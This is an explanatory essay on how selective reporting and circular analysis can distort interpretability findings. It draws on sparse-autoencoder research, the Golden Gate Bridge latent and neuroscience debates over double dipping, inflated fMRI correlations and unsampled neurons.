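# Selection effects and circular analysis in interpretability research

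## What would it mean for interpretability's successes to be unrepresentative?

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the computation it produces. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the network performs well, without recording what any one value is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. Their best-known results match part of a network to an idea that a person can name, such as a country, a famous person or a mistake in computer code.

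A selection effect arises when the cases that reach a reader differ systematically from the full set of cases. Interpretability is open to this because a modern network has far more parts than anyone could inspect, so every paper shows only a tiny fraction of them. If the parts shown are tidier than the rest, readers can conclude that networks are tidier than they are, even when every published example is accurate. Examples messier than the rest would mislead readers in the other direction.

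### Neurons, latents and circuits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, and in some layers each number is the activation of one neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a neuron that would be easy to interpret because it corresponds to one human concept and little else. Its activation is large whenever the token is the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and a researcher who changes the activation by hand can push the model's output towards or away from blue things.

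Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers). One common explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. If so, individual neurons are the wrong unit to study.

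The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find a better unit. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a layer's list of numbers, x, as a sum of items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across the whole layer, and each f is a number, zero or larger, for how strongly that pattern is present at the current token. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total size of the f's. The second penalty drives most f's to zero, so only a few dictionary items are active at each token. The dictionary items are latents, though most papers call them "features". Interpretability researchers also use that word for neurons, directions and parts of circuits, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out.

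The most familiar latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found it by training three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million latents. The first evidence was a set of top-activating examples, taken from the 20 texts that activated the latent most strongly. These examples mention the bridge. The latent also fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the team set the latent's activation to ten times the highest value they had seen, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

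Nobody can go through millions of latents in this way, so researchers have another language model read the texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reproduces a typical set of instructions. The model receives texts on which a latent activates strongly and must describe the pattern they all share in a sentence or two, or say that the pattern is unclear. Researchers usually score this automated description by how well a model can predict the latent's activations from it alone.

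Knowing what a unit responds to doesn't tell researchers how the network uses it. To find that out, they look for circuits, which are subsets of components that together carry out a task. In a very small example from Templeton and colleagues, Claude completed a passage in which John asks to be alone and the text continues "John feels". Two latents did most to favour "sad" over "happy", one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Barez and colleagues caution that such an account may be partial, because finding one causal route to an output does not rule out others.

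### What one good latent can establish

The bridge latent is relevant to three claims. The existence claim is that clean units occur in real networks. The prevalence claim is that they are common, so a unit drawn at random would probably be clean. The whole-model claim is that someone could understand a network through such units and miss little of importance.

A good example supports only the existence claim. If the tests on the bridge latent are sound, it exists, even if the researchers hand-picked it. Hand-picking does matter for prevalence, because a long search can turn up many clean latents even when they are rare. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million live ones. If only one live latent in 100,000 were clean, there would still be about 120 clean latents to choose examples from.

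The researchers distinguished between showing that interpretable latents exist and showing that they are typical. Bricken and colleagues present their close studies of single latents as an "existence proof" and argue separately, from other evidence, that the typical latent is interpretable and that the latents together account for a non-trivial part of the layer. Templeton and colleagues include the Golden Gate Bridge latent and three others "just to demonstrate that interpretable features exist". They state that they chose these four for their straightforward interpretations and that the four are not representative. To compare typical latents with typical neurons, they sampled 100 of each at random. The greater risk is that people who learn about the bridge latent from a talk or a news story are unlikely to hear the caveat.

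The whole-model claim could fail even if every latent were clean. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Their reconstructions may also have missed up to 35% of the variance in the activations of the layer they studied. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that the latents an autoencoder finds are only one of the possible ways to divide up a network's activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems.

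Prevalence and coverage matter for safety work. A monitor that watches a "deception" latent will mislead its users if the latent usually means something else, and a search for a hidden capability proves little if much of the model lies outside the dictionary. Researchers are already pursuing such uses. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved from its old goal of full understanding by decomposition towards monitoring models' internal activations and tracing the causes of misbehaviour.

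### Three filters between a model and a reader

Before readers hear about a unit, researchers have to look at it, analyse it and publish the results. Each step can favour units that are easy to interpret, even if everyone acts in good faith.

The way researchers choose units to study can make their successes unrepresentative. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents that are active on computer code because code allows precise statements about what is correct, and they picked their four opening examples partly because automated scoring is more reliable on simple concepts. These are good reasons, but a unit with a simple, checkable meaning is almost by definition a clean unit, so they favor the very qualities whose frequency is in question. Researchers can also start with a concept and look for units that represent it. To test for coverage, the same team gave the model phrases such as "The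 physicist Richard Feynman" and inspected the five most active latents. This method can only find units for ideas that somebody has already thought of. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may also use concepts for which people have no words, and that researchers have hardly explored these.

Analysis comes next, and the bridge latent shows how much depends on it. Templeton and colleagues asked a language model to grade about 1,000 of the latent's activations for relevance to the bridge, on a scale from 0 to 3. The strong activations fitted the description very well. The weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and various monuments. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critic read the published graph by eye and concluded that the label fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations, and that the median text on which it is active is irrelevant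 to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour and that very weak ones may not mean much. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different counts of clean latents. This latent counts as clean if judged by its top 20 texts, but may not if judged by a random sample of all the texts that activate it. A prevalence figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers decided which latents were clean.

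Publication is the hardest of the three filters to see from outside, because a failed interpretation may appear only in an appendix or never be written up. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, warns that the field's narrow scope may lead to "cherry-picked" achievements without broader evaluation. The networks studied are also a selection, since researchers work on models they can access and afford. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) asks what a representative sample of language models would be, but finds no settled answer.

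Selection can cause two different problems. The first is selective reporting, where everything in the paper is accurate but the cases are untypical. The bridge latent would be an example if readers took it for an average latent. The second is distorted measurement. Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 units with a noisy test, keeps the ten highest and reports those same scores as the quality of the ten. Some of the ten scored high by luck, and their scores would fall on fresh data. Neuroscientists call this double dipping or circular analysis. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warn in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that it can distort descriptive statistics and invalidate statistical tests.

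Inflated scores and unrepresentative examples need different fixes. Testing the bridge latent on fresh texts would correct an inflated score, but it would not make the latent more typical. Choosing units at random keeps the selection from favoring atypical ones, but the scores will still be too high if the scoring method inflates them for every unit.

### How far selection can shift the picture

A short formula shows the size of the effect. Let π be the prevalence of clean units in some stated population, a the chance that a clean unit reaches print, and b the chance that an unclean unit does. Then

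share of clean units among those in print = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

The numerator counts the clean units that are published, and the denominator counts all the units that are published. Suppose, for illustration, that π = 0.2, a = 0.5 and b = 0.02. Of 1,000 units, 200 are clean, and 100 of those are published. The other 800 are unclean, and 16 of those are published. A reader sees 116 units, of which 100 (86%) are clean, although only 20% of the units in the network are clean.

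The odds of clean to unclean units in print equal the odds in the network multiplied by a/b. Here the network's odds are 1 to 4 and a/b is 25, so the odds in print are 6.25 to 1. The shift depends on how much more likely clean units are to be published than unclean ones, not on the overall rate of publication. A field could report half of its units or one in a million with the same result. A ratio as large as 25 need not come from a single decision, because the ratios at each filter multiply. If clean units were three times as likely as unclean ones to get through each of the three filters, the combined ratio would be 27.

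Nobody can therefore infer the prevalence of clean units from their share in print without knowing the ratio. An 86% share in print could result from a 25-fold preference for clean units if they make up 20% of the network, from a preference of about 119-fold if they make up 5%, or from no preference if they make up 86%.

The formula describes selective reporting and assumes that "clean" units are truly clean. Distortion adds a further error. Some of the 16 unclean units in print may have been honestly reported as tangled, but a flattering analysis may have made others look clean. In that case, more than 86% of the published units would appear clean to readers.

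Selection can also make a network look less orderly than it is. If the two chances are swapped, so that a = 0.02 and b = 0.5, the same 1,000 units yield 4 published clean units and 400 published unclean ones. Clean units then make up about 1% of the published units, although they are a fifth of the network. A preference for puzzling units could have this effect, and so could an incomplete list. The critic of the bridge latent checked whether 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed for its smallest dictionary had counterparts on the list for its largest. Only 7 did, and the critic took this as evidence that autoencoders do not find a consistent set of concepts. A reader of the critique replied that the published lists were probably not exhaustive, so some of the missing latents might exist but be unlisted.

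Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes a similar complaint about a much larger body of work. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread a few canonical cases, most famously the cat-and-car neuron, and that much of the field concluded from them that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. The early work relied heavily on one image model, InceptionV1, whose last layer seemed to consist almost entirely of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata attributes this largely to flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools for studying it, and reports that the last layer becomes legible with ordinary architectural improvements. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, the field generalized from a network that was unusually disordered.

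## What did neuroscience learn about selecting its data?

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before interpretability researchers did, because their instruments also record far more than anyone can report. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), for example, tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically around 100,000, and takes a reading from each every few seconds. Researchers then usually concentrate on a region of interest, a group of voxels chosen for closer study, and their results depend a lot on how they choose it.

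Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked how often researchers used the same data to choose voxels and to measure them. They examined all 134 fMRI papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), they found at least one selective analysis whose result was not independent of the selection. Another 20 papers (14%) gave too little detail to judge. A paper counted toward the 42% even if its main claim rested on something else, and the team could not tell how large the distortions were. They did not think that the main claims of all these studies were wrong.

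### Two demonstrations

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how bad the distortion can get by applying widely accepted methods to data that they knew lacked the effect being tested. Their first demonstration began with a real experiment, in which volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, reflects the kind of object, the task, or both.

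They first used all the scanning runs to choose voxels, keeping any whose activity differed between two conditions at p < 0.001. Then they split the data, using the odd-numbered runs for training and the even-numbered runs for testing. In each half, they averaged the activity for each condition into one pattern. They labelled each test pattern according to which of two training patterns it correlated with more strongly, so chance accuracy was 50%. Accuracy was above 90% for both the object category and the task.

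The team then replaced the brain data with random numbers and got equivalent results. They had selected voxels using the whole session before splitting the data into training and test halves. Among thousands of noisy voxels, some will by chance be more active in one task than in the other over the whole session, and in these voxels the noise tends to favor the same task in both halves. Once the researchers keep only those voxels, the odd runs appear to predict the even runs, even though the data are random.

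When the team chose voxels with independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% but remained significant, in line with an earlier study. So the category finding was real, but the task finding was an artefact of the flawed analysis, in which both accuracies had been above 90%.

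Kriegeskorte and colleagues argued that choosing voxels using all the data is fundamentally the same mistake as testing a classifier on its training data. They described selection as a crude kind of weighting, in which every voxel gets a weight of one or zero. Finer weights can fit noise even more easily. With 100 voxels, for example, a linear classifier can perfectly separate 100 data points into two groups even if both groups come from the same distribution. Researchers already knew to avoid the classifier error, and the team had not seen it in the systems neuroscience literature.

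The second demonstration shows that the problem remains even if the selection is statistically rigorous and finds a truly active region. The team simulated a brain volume of 18,000 voxels under four conditions, A to D. A block of 100 voxels was equally active in A and B and inactive in C and D, and the rest was noise. They searched for voxels more active in A than in D, correcting properly for the number of tests, and found the block. But the edges of the selected region were slightly off, because noise had pushed some voxels over the threshold and others under it.

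They then averaged the voxels they had found and compared A with B, where the true difference was zero. In 100 repetitions, the difference was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 and at p < 0.01 in 9, while a valid test should give about 5 and 1. This happened because both comparisons use the measurement of A. If the noise in the conditions is independent and equally large, the noise in A − D and the noise in A − B have a correlation of 0.5. A voxel whose measurement in A was raised by noise is more likely to pass the first test, and the same noise favors A in the second.

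### What the team recommended

Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed that researchers first ask whether they need to select data at all. Often they can instead map the whole brain, report every location in the same way and correct for the number of tests. If they need to select, they should show that the selection could not have influenced the result, for example because they defined the region by anatomy alone. Otherwise they should select with one part of the data and measure with another. Cross-validation, which repeats this with different splits, wastes less data, but they have to redo the selection within every split. As a last resort, they can keep a biased result and mark it as biased in both the figure and the text.

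Showing that a selection is harmless is harder than it looks, because a selection that seems to favor neither condition can still bias the test. Suppose researchers pick the voxels with the highest average response to A and B together, and then test whether A and B differ. If there are more trials of A than of B, the average for B is noisier, so the selection favors voxels where noise happened to raise the average for B.

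Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, worked out a remedy for recordings of brain waves, where researchers have to choose a time window to analyse. Let Ā and B̄ be the averages of n_A and n_B independent trials, each with noise variance σ². If researchers select on the simple mean of the two averages, the selection and the test share some noise:

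covariance of (Ā + B̄)/2 with Ā − B̄ = (σ²/n_A − σ²/n_B)/2

This covariance is zero only when the trial counts are equal. If the researchers instead pool all the trials, weighting each equally, the selection measure becomes (n_A·Ā + n_B·B̄)/(n_A + n_B). Its covariance with Ā − B̄ is (σ² − σ²)/(n_A + n_B), which is zero whatever the counts. Using the same data twice is therefore not always wrong, but when the counts differ, whether it biases the result depends only on how the researchers average the trials.

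Circular analysis continued despite the warning. A decade later, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) still listed it among the errors that reviewers should expect. In one of its examples, researchers find that a manipulation has no overall effect on a population of neurons, so they group the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The manipulation then appears to make the quiet neurons more active and the busy ones less active. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because neurons that were unusually quiet or busy by chance tend to be closer to the average when measured again.

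### Correlations that were too high

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) started with published studies that reported very strong correlations between people's brain activity and their emotions or personalities. In one study of 13 people, distress at social rejection correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex.

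They doubted that the instruments could support such numbers. When two measures are unreliable, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe between them is lower than the true one:

expected observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Vul and colleagues estimated the reliability of personality measures at no more than about 0.8 and the reliability of fMRI measures at about 0.7. Even a perfect underlying relationship should then produce an observed correlation of only about 0.74, but the literature contained many higher correlations.

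Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles and asked the authors how they had calculated their correlations. Of the 53 who gave details, 28 had correlated every voxel with the behavioural measure, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. To illustrate the effect of this selection, Vul and colleagues compared temperature readings from a weather station in Alaska with 3,315 financial instruments on the New York Stock Exchange over ten trading days. They kept only the best matches and obtained an average correlation of −0.87.

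The method can also produce a false contrast between two groups. In one study of jealousy, activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. In another brain area, the correlations were 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the first location for its high correlation in men and the second for its high correlation in women, so selection had inflated only the high figures. Random data could have produced the same apparent sex difference.

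The paper drew several replies. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended searching the whole brain as a valid one-step way to find regions with a reliable correlation. They argued that noise alone would rarely produce such large correlations at typical sample sizes, that Vul and colleagues had set the ceiling wrongly, and that the bias was only about 0.12.

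In their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009), Vul and colleagues noted that even the defenders accepted that the correlations were inflated. The two sides disagreed about how much, and about whether anyone had read the numbers as real effect sizes. Vul and colleagues quoted several papers in which researchers plainly had. They knew of only one reanalysis that showed the size of the inflation. In it, a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, which roughly halves the share of variation explained, from 66% to 31%. One case can't establish the typical size of the bias, but it shows that the bias can be much larger than 0.12.

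Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples more than double use of the data. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 and researchers test 20 people at p < 0.005. Only correlations of about 0.6 or more will be significant, so every significant result overestimates the true value. In Yarkoni's simulations, the significant correlations averaged 0.69, even though each test was independent. Real studies show the same pattern. For one personality trait, a study of 14 people found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, and a later study of 53 people found −0.28.

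Yarkoni's argument also affects claims about specialisation. If neuroticism correlated at 0.3 with activity across half the brain, a study of 20 people would probably detect only a couple of small regions, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.80. The researchers would then report that neuroticism is strongly linked to a few specific regions, when it is actually weakly linked to a great many. This is the most worrying result of the debate for anyone counting clean correspondences, because a strict threshold can make a diffuse relationship look local.

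### The dead salmon

The best-known warning from this period, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009), concerns a different error. The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then looked for voxels that were more active during the photographs than during rest.

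Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the common threshold of p < 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. At that threshold, we would expect about eight false positives by chance, and the usual smoothing of the images makes neighbouring voxels likely to pass together. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a much looser threshold.

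The salmon study shows the danger of searching many places without correcting for multiple tests. This correction helps researchers decide whether an effect exists, but it does not make their estimate of the effect's size accurate. In their second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues corrected for multiple tests and still got four times too many false positives at the next step.

### Tests that almost cannot fail

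Fresh data would expose all of the errors above, but *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes one that can pass every replication. In what Rubinov calls a circular analysis of knowledge, researchers propose a new feature of the brain that merely restates something neuroscientists already knew. They then test it against a null model that leaves out that knowledge, so the test is almost certain to favor the feature. Similarly, it would be easy to show that heart sounds are louder in beating hearts than in still ones, but that would not show that the sounds help to pump blood.

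One of Rubinov's main examples is the claim that the cortex has a "small-world" structure, with many tight clusters of connections and many shortcuts between distant parts. Researchers usually test this claim against random networks that keep each region's number of connections but lack the known clusters, or modules. Networks with connected modules are already small-world, so researchers learn little from the test except that the cortex has modules.

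Rubinov illustrates the problem with a toy cortical network and an invented feature, a "controllable core" of regions that are easy to activate. The network scored 3.02 on this feature. Random networks without the known modules had a median score of 2.72, with 95% of scores between 2.62 and 2.88, so the feature looked highly significant. But random networks that included the modules had a median of 3.00 and a range of 2.87 to 3.12, and against these the same score was no longer significant (p = 0.36).

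Rubinov judged that 56% of the network neuroscience studies he evaluated, from ten journals over five years, contained at least one such analysis. Extrapolating from this, he roughly estimated that more than three thousand studies in a decade did. Both figures depend on his view of what counted as established knowledge, and he did not assess how much the problem affected each study's conclusions. The same problem can arise in interpretability. A network with random weights is a useful null model, but a result that beats it may show only that the trained network reflects familiar facts about language.

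### The neurons that electrodes miss

The mistakes so far all happen after the data are collected, but researchers who record single neurons face selection earlier, because electrodes detect some neurons more readily than others. Olshausen described this problem in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, which concerns the primary visual cortex (V1), one of the most studied parts of the brain. Researchers usually recorded one V1 neuron at a time while showing an animal simple bars, spots and gratings. They tended to find neurons that had large electrical signals, fired often, or responded visibly to these images.

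Olshausen estimated that researchers recording from V1 missed 5–10% of neurons because the signals were too small, another 5–10% because the neurons seemed unresponsive, and 50–60% because the neurons fired too rarely. Allowing for overlap, he called it "generous" to say that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of the population. *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), by Olshausen and David Field, multiplies that 40% by the estimated 30–40% of response variation that standard models explain in the neurons studied. This gives roughly 15% of V1 explained, leaving the "other 85%" unexplained. These are informed guesses, but even large errors in them would leave most of V1 unexplained.

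Researchers who notice only neurons above a certain level of activity miss the rest and overestimate the average firing rate. Suppose firing rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one spike per second, one of the cases Olshausen considers, and researchers notice only neurons that fire at least once per second. They will see 37% of the neurons, and those neurons will average two spikes per second, twice the mean for all neurons.

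Olshausen thought that the stimuli and the theories were biased too. A patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has more than 10^100 possible versions, so any experiment can show only a tiny fraction of them. Researchers had long sorted V1 neurons into "simple" and "complex" types, and he asked whether these types are real or a result of testing neurons with bars of light. He also complained that pressure to tell a story leads researchers to show where a theory works and omit where it fails.

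Neuroscientists still disagree about how many neurons are silent. Shoham, O'Connor and Segev (2006), in *How silent is the brain*, reviewed evidence that many brain areas are much less active than neuroscientists had assumed. They suggested the name "dark neurons" for cells that electrodes would tend to miss because they fire rarely or only in response to very specific stimuli. Ovsepian later argued that most neurons in the intact brain never fire, but Neuroskeptic (2019), in *Silent Neurons*, was not convinced. The question is hard to settle with a recording, because a neuron that stays silent for an hour may still fire in response to a stimulus that nobody showed the animal.

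Researchers also can't assume that quiet neurons are unimportant. NYU Langone's *Silent-Type Cells Play Greater Role in Brain Behavior Than Previously Thought* describes experiments on rodents at NYU School of Medicine in which some of the cells that were least active during a task appeared to matter most for doing it correctly.

### One person in a hundred pictures

The closest biological analogue of the Golden Gate Bridge latent is the "concept cell". Doctors implant electrodes in the brains of some patients with severe epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures. Researchers showed pictures to such patients and found neurons that responded to many different photographs of one celebrity, most famously Jennifer Aniston, and to hardly any of the other pictures shown.

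Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, used these recordings to draw conclusions about the whole population of neurons. They accounted for how many pictures the patients had seen and how many recorded neurons had responded to none of them. They estimated that a typical neuron responds to about half a percent of the things a person could see. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, that is roughly 50 to 150 things per neuron.

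A simple calculation shows how such a neuron can pass for a Jennifer Aniston cell. Suppose that it responds to each thing independently with probability a = 0.005, and that researchers show 100 pictures of different things. Then

chance of at least one response = 1 − (1 − a)^100 ≈ 39%

chance of exactly one response = 100 × a × (1 − a)^99 ≈ 30%

Of the neurons that respond to any picture, about 77% (30 of 39) respond to exactly one. Each of these looks selective for that picture in the experiment, although it would respond to dozens of other things that the patient never saw. The exact share will differ in practice because real responses are not independent. For example, a neuron may prefer people from the same television series.

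By the same calculation, a neuron that responds to only one thing in 2,000 has about a 5% chance of responding to at least one of the 100 pictures, so researchers will usually discard it as unresponsive. Screening with a small set of pictures therefore biases the results in both directions, by making moderately selective neurons look more selective than they are and by excluding many of the most selective ones.

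### Surveys that did not hand-pick

In the past decade, large teams have tried to record from neurons without choosing them for their responses. *A large-scale standardized physiological survey reveals functional organization of the mouse visual cortex* (de Vries, Lecoq et al., 2020) describes one such effort, the Allen Brain Observatory. The team imaged nearly 60,000 neurons in 243 awake mice, across six visual areas and four layers of the cortex. They used the same procedure for every neuron, with stimuli that ranged from moving gratings to natural films.

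The team grouped the neurons by which stimuli they responded to reliably. The largest group did not respond reliably to any of them, and it made up a larger share of the neurons in higher visual areas. A researcher using the older method of moving an electrode until a neuron responded to a grating would have passed over most of these cells. They may still have a clear function, because they may respond to things outside the stimulus set or to the animal's own movements and state. But the result shows that the textbook description of a visual neuron was a poor guide to what a randomly chosen one would do.

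The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, extended this approach to the whole mouse brain in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025). Twelve laboratories trained mice on the same task, which was to turn a small wheel to move a striped pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre. They recorded 621,733 units (signals that software attributes to single neurons) from 279 brain areas, using 699 probe insertions in 139 mice.

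Signals about the visual pattern appeared briefly in the classical visual areas first, and then in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. Activity related to the coming movement was present almost everywhere. Laboratories that each studied one chosen region could easily have credited it with a special role in movement, because few would have recorded from neighbouring regions. Choosing regions this way had made the brain seem more neatly divided than it is.

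Both surveys still involved some selection. The microscope could detect only neurons that the researchers had genetically altered to glow when active, and probes miss neurons that never fire. The brain-wide map's strictest quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, about 12% of the recorded units. Unlike in older work, the teams set these criteria in advance, applied them uniformly and published them, so other researchers can work out what is missing.

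### Where the comparison with artificial networks holds

Studying an artificial network removes several of these difficulties. The same weights and text produce the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so there is no scanner noise for a selection to pick up. Researchers can record every neuron, including those that never fire. They can also rerun an experiment exactly, or change one activation and observe the effect. Yarkoni recommended larger samples, which are extremely expensive with human volunteers but often require only some extra computing time in interpretability research.

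The choice of inputs still introduces chance. A latent's score on 1,000 texts would differ on another 1,000, so when researchers report the same scores they used to select latents, those scores partly reflect luck in the choice of texts, much as brain-imaging results can reflect scanner noise. As with concept cells, a latent can seem to respond to only one thing because the dataset contains few of the other things that would activate it. Researchers can also count a network's silent units, but they can't interpret them without finding an input that activates them.

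A sample can also be smaller than it seems. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against counting many measurements from one subject as if they came from many subjects. By the same logic, a million latents from one language model can support a claim about that model, but they are a sample of one for a claim about language models in general.

A bigger difference is that interpretability researchers can choose their units of study, such as neurons, latents, attention heads or directions, whereas biologists argue about which neurons they have missed but didn't design the neurons. Interpretability researchers even create the latents, by training a dictionary on a network's activations. Kriegeskorte and colleagues count weighting as a form of selection, so fitting the dictionary is also selection, and it happens before anyone has looked at a latent.

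Better recordings alone do not solve this. Rubinov cites an experiment in which researchers applied popular neuroscientific analyses to ideal data from a computer chip and could not explain how the chip works. Researchers studying an artificial network also have complete data, but they still have to decide what to compare it with and supply the labels. In the voxel studies, the experimenters knew which task each volunteer was doing and had fixed the categories beforehand. By contrast, a latent's description usually comes from its top-activating examples, so the texts used to choose the label can also appear to confirm it.

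## Where do interpretability researchers look?

Before researchers can label a neuron or a latent, they have to choose a network, a part of it to examine, and often a task for it to perform. They usually have sensible reasons for these choices, but the choices tend to favor whatever is easy to understand, as with Templeton and colleagues' preference for latents active on code.

### The same few networks

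*Unboxing the Black Box* lists eleven milestones in the field from 2020 to 2023 and names the networks studied in ten of them. Three used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and two of those used its smallest version. Three more used toy models or other very small networks. The rest include InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts moves in a board game.

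Model size limits researchers less than it used to. Templeton and colleagues worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Cammarata reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters. But most circuit analyses still cover a single model, and often a single checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training), as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically doesn't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it too, or whether GPT-2 Small would develop it again if retrained from a different random start.

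Studies of whether findings carry over from one set of weights to another have had mixed results. In one study that Biderman and colleagues describe, the overall mechanism stayed the same across model sizes and stages of training, but the neurons that carried it out kept changing. In others, even the mechanism differed between training runs. A statement such as "this neuron detects indirect objects" may therefore be true of only one set of weights.

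The induction head is an exception. It is an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dalloway" has occurred once and "Mrs" appears again, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely. Researchers have followed induction heads through training and across different settings, and have found that the heads' role is more complicated than it first seemed. For instance, models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised that task.

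The choice of language narrows the sample too. Where developers have described their training data, it is often at least 90% English, yet researchers usually draw conclusions about language models in general.

### Tasks with a known answer

Circuit research favors artificial tasks, partly because of its main method, activation patching. Researchers run the network on a normal prompt and save its activations, then run it on a corrupted prompt that makes it answer incorrectly. They then rerun the corrupted prompt with some of the saved activations put back. If the right answer returns, the restored components probably matter for producing it.

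The method is easiest to use with pairs of prompts that differ by a word or two and have one correct continuation. So researchers write templates such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Most requests to a language model have no single correct next word and no obvious corrupted version to compare with, so researchers who use the method tend to avoid studying them.

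In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper criticized the tasks that interpretability researchers chose to study. He said that none of the popular ones seemed especially important for safety, and that the papers did not explain why they had been chosen. He thought some results could in effect be p-hacked, meaning that researchers might have tried many things and written up what worked. He also argued that simple tasks made the work unrealistically easy, because nobody needs a neural network for a task if a person can guess the algorithm in advance.

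Casper did not point to any task that researchers had tried and then dropped without reporting it, and an unexplained choice is not necessarily biased. Researchers could also reply that exploration has to start somewhere. Casper partly agreed. He wanted exploratory work on toy problems to continue, but not to take up most of the field's effort.

The best advertisement for toy problems is modular addition. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that they had trained to add two numbers, a and b, and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. They found that the network converts the numbers into waves. For a handful of whole numbers k, it computes something close to

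score of answer c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1. For wrong answers, the cosines take different values and partly cancel. When the researchers removed these frequencies from the network's activity, it could no longer add, but removing the other frequencies did no harm. Casper himself wrote that this study and earlier work on neurons that detect curves left little room for plausible doubt.

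This would be hard to repeat elsewhere, though, because the researchers knew the exact formula the network had to compute, and no such formula exists for a task like summarising a court judgment.

Some researchers have since become more explicit about how they choose problems. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that Google DeepMind's team now picks problems that it considers critical for advanced AI to go well and that suit its comparative advantage. Stating this rule lets readers dispute it, but the tasks it selects still aren't a representative sample and aren't intended to be.

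### Units that caught the eye

Casper's other main complaint was about feature visualisations, which are images that a computer generates, by many small adjustments, to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The best-known ones are striking and easy to describe. Casper invited readers to compare them with random examples from OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of such images. He showed some from a deep layer of the network Inception-v4, which looked much murkier, and said that in his experience they were typical.

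He compared the images informally, by eye, and a deep layer of one network may be harder to interpret than another layer or another network for reasons unrelated to cherry-picking. But he had worked with these images often, and anyone could check his claim by browsing the collection.

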